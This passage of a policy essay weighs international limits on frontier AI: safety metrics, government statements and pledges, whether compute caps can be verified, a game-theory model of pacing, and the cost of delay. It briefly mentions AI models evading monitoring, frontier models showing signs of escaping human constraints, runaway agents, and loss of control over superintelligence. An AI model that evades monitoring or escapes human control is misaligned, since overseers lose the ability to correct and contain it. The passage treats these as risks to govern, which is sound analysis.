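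Perplexity is still useful for safety because it tracks the general ability on which dangerous skills partly depend, and Pachocki proposed using it alongside other measurements. But it is an average over ordinary text, so a model's skill at breaking into computers has little effect on it. Kaplan wants to add direct measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are much more closely related to the dangers people fear.

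### Statements and commitments by governments

Since the summer of 2026, governments have made many statements about superintelligence but far fewer commitments. According to Aguirre's institute, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the UN General Assembly in September that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards.

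Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reported that on November 23 Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework, backed by independent oversight, within a year. The deadline makes his request more concrete, but he cannot force any government to meet it. His term ends on December 31, so his successor would have to pursue the request.

The positions of the United States and China matter most, since their companies build nearly all frontier models. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved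 in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

The two countries had taken a more practical step in September, when the United States announced a channel for them to report AI incidents to each other. The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other, though it does not limit AI development.

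China's official warnings about AI have also become stronger. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that such views are respectable within the party, but it doesn't show that China would accept inspections.

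The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 9, comes closer to a commitment. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". That qualifier could let a company refuse all outside testing without breaking its promise. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

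Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. So far it is a plan for negotiations. Anthropic's 14-day wait is short, but it is more specific than anything these governments have agreed, because an evaluator inside the company could check whether Anthropic kept to it.

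### Whether anyone could verify a limit

Plan A's supporters describe its checks as "trustless", meaning that neither country would have to take the other's word. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each side would still have to trust the first declaration of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying. He adds that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet, and that monitoring can reveal a breach without giving either country a reason to stay in the agreement once the balance of power has changed.

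The amount of computing that escapes the count could matter a great deal. Suppose the world had the equivalent of 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. If inspectors tracked 98.5% of them, 300,000 would remain. Somebody who gathered those and ran them for 100 days could do

300,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁷

operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Hiding so many chips and their power supply would be hard, but the required amount would shrink. If the computing needed for a given result kept halving every nine months, then after ten years the same result would take about 10²³ operations, less than GPT-3 used. MIRI's drafters restrict research as well as chips, which would slow this down, but a government can hide a few researchers much more easily than a data centre.

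*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, gives a more hopeful assessment of some agreements and describes workable ways to verify them, including computations that let inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying secrets. It predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, and recommends research now to make later verification cheaper. That research would be worthwhile even for people unsure whether they want a limit, and it is essentially what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for.

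### Those who do not sign

A limit could also reward whoever ignores it. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that this problem is less hopeless than it looks. They compare it to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only out of fear that the others will leave.

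With invented values for two companies, the choice might look like this:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Value of pacing | 4 | 0 |
| Value of racing | 3 | 2 |

If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability p, pacing is the better choice when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

or when p is above two-thirds. With three rivals who must all pace, and who decide independently, each would have to seem about 87% likely to do so. Inspections help by raising p. Landemore and Tang add that evaluators whom the companies hire, using limits the companies set, cannot reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states.

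Their argument depends on the table's value of 3 for racing alone. If that value were 5, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and reassurance would not help. A government that expects superintelligence to give its owner lasting military dominance may well value racing alone at 5. One that expects the owner to lose control of the superintelligence should value racing alone at far less than 3. Persuading governments of the danger may therefore matter as much as inspecting them.

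Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, so a one-year pause by the United States alone could erase it. The AI Futures Project replies that a slower America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The United States would then lose less of its lead by acting alone, but China could still catch up to some extent, and the slowdown in China would be smaller if Chinese researchers already find most improvements themselves.

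### Benefits lost by waiting

Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which would make delay very expensive. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a limit delayed a cure by one year, and nothing else mattered, it would save as many lives as it cost by lowering the chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people by

10 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.12%

Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, and that an extra year of safety research would cut it by a tenth, to 9%, should accept a year's delay, while someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 should refuse it. This calculation leaves out other diseases, poverty and future generations. Some of these strengthen the case for delay and others weaken it.

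The size of the loss also depends on the limit's design. Clinical trials would take years in any case, and a ban on superintelligence need not affect existing models. The loss would be larger under MIRI's treaty than under a waiting period, because the treaty restricts training itself. Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts only research on making future models more capable, so hospitals and laboratories could in principle use a new model from the first day.
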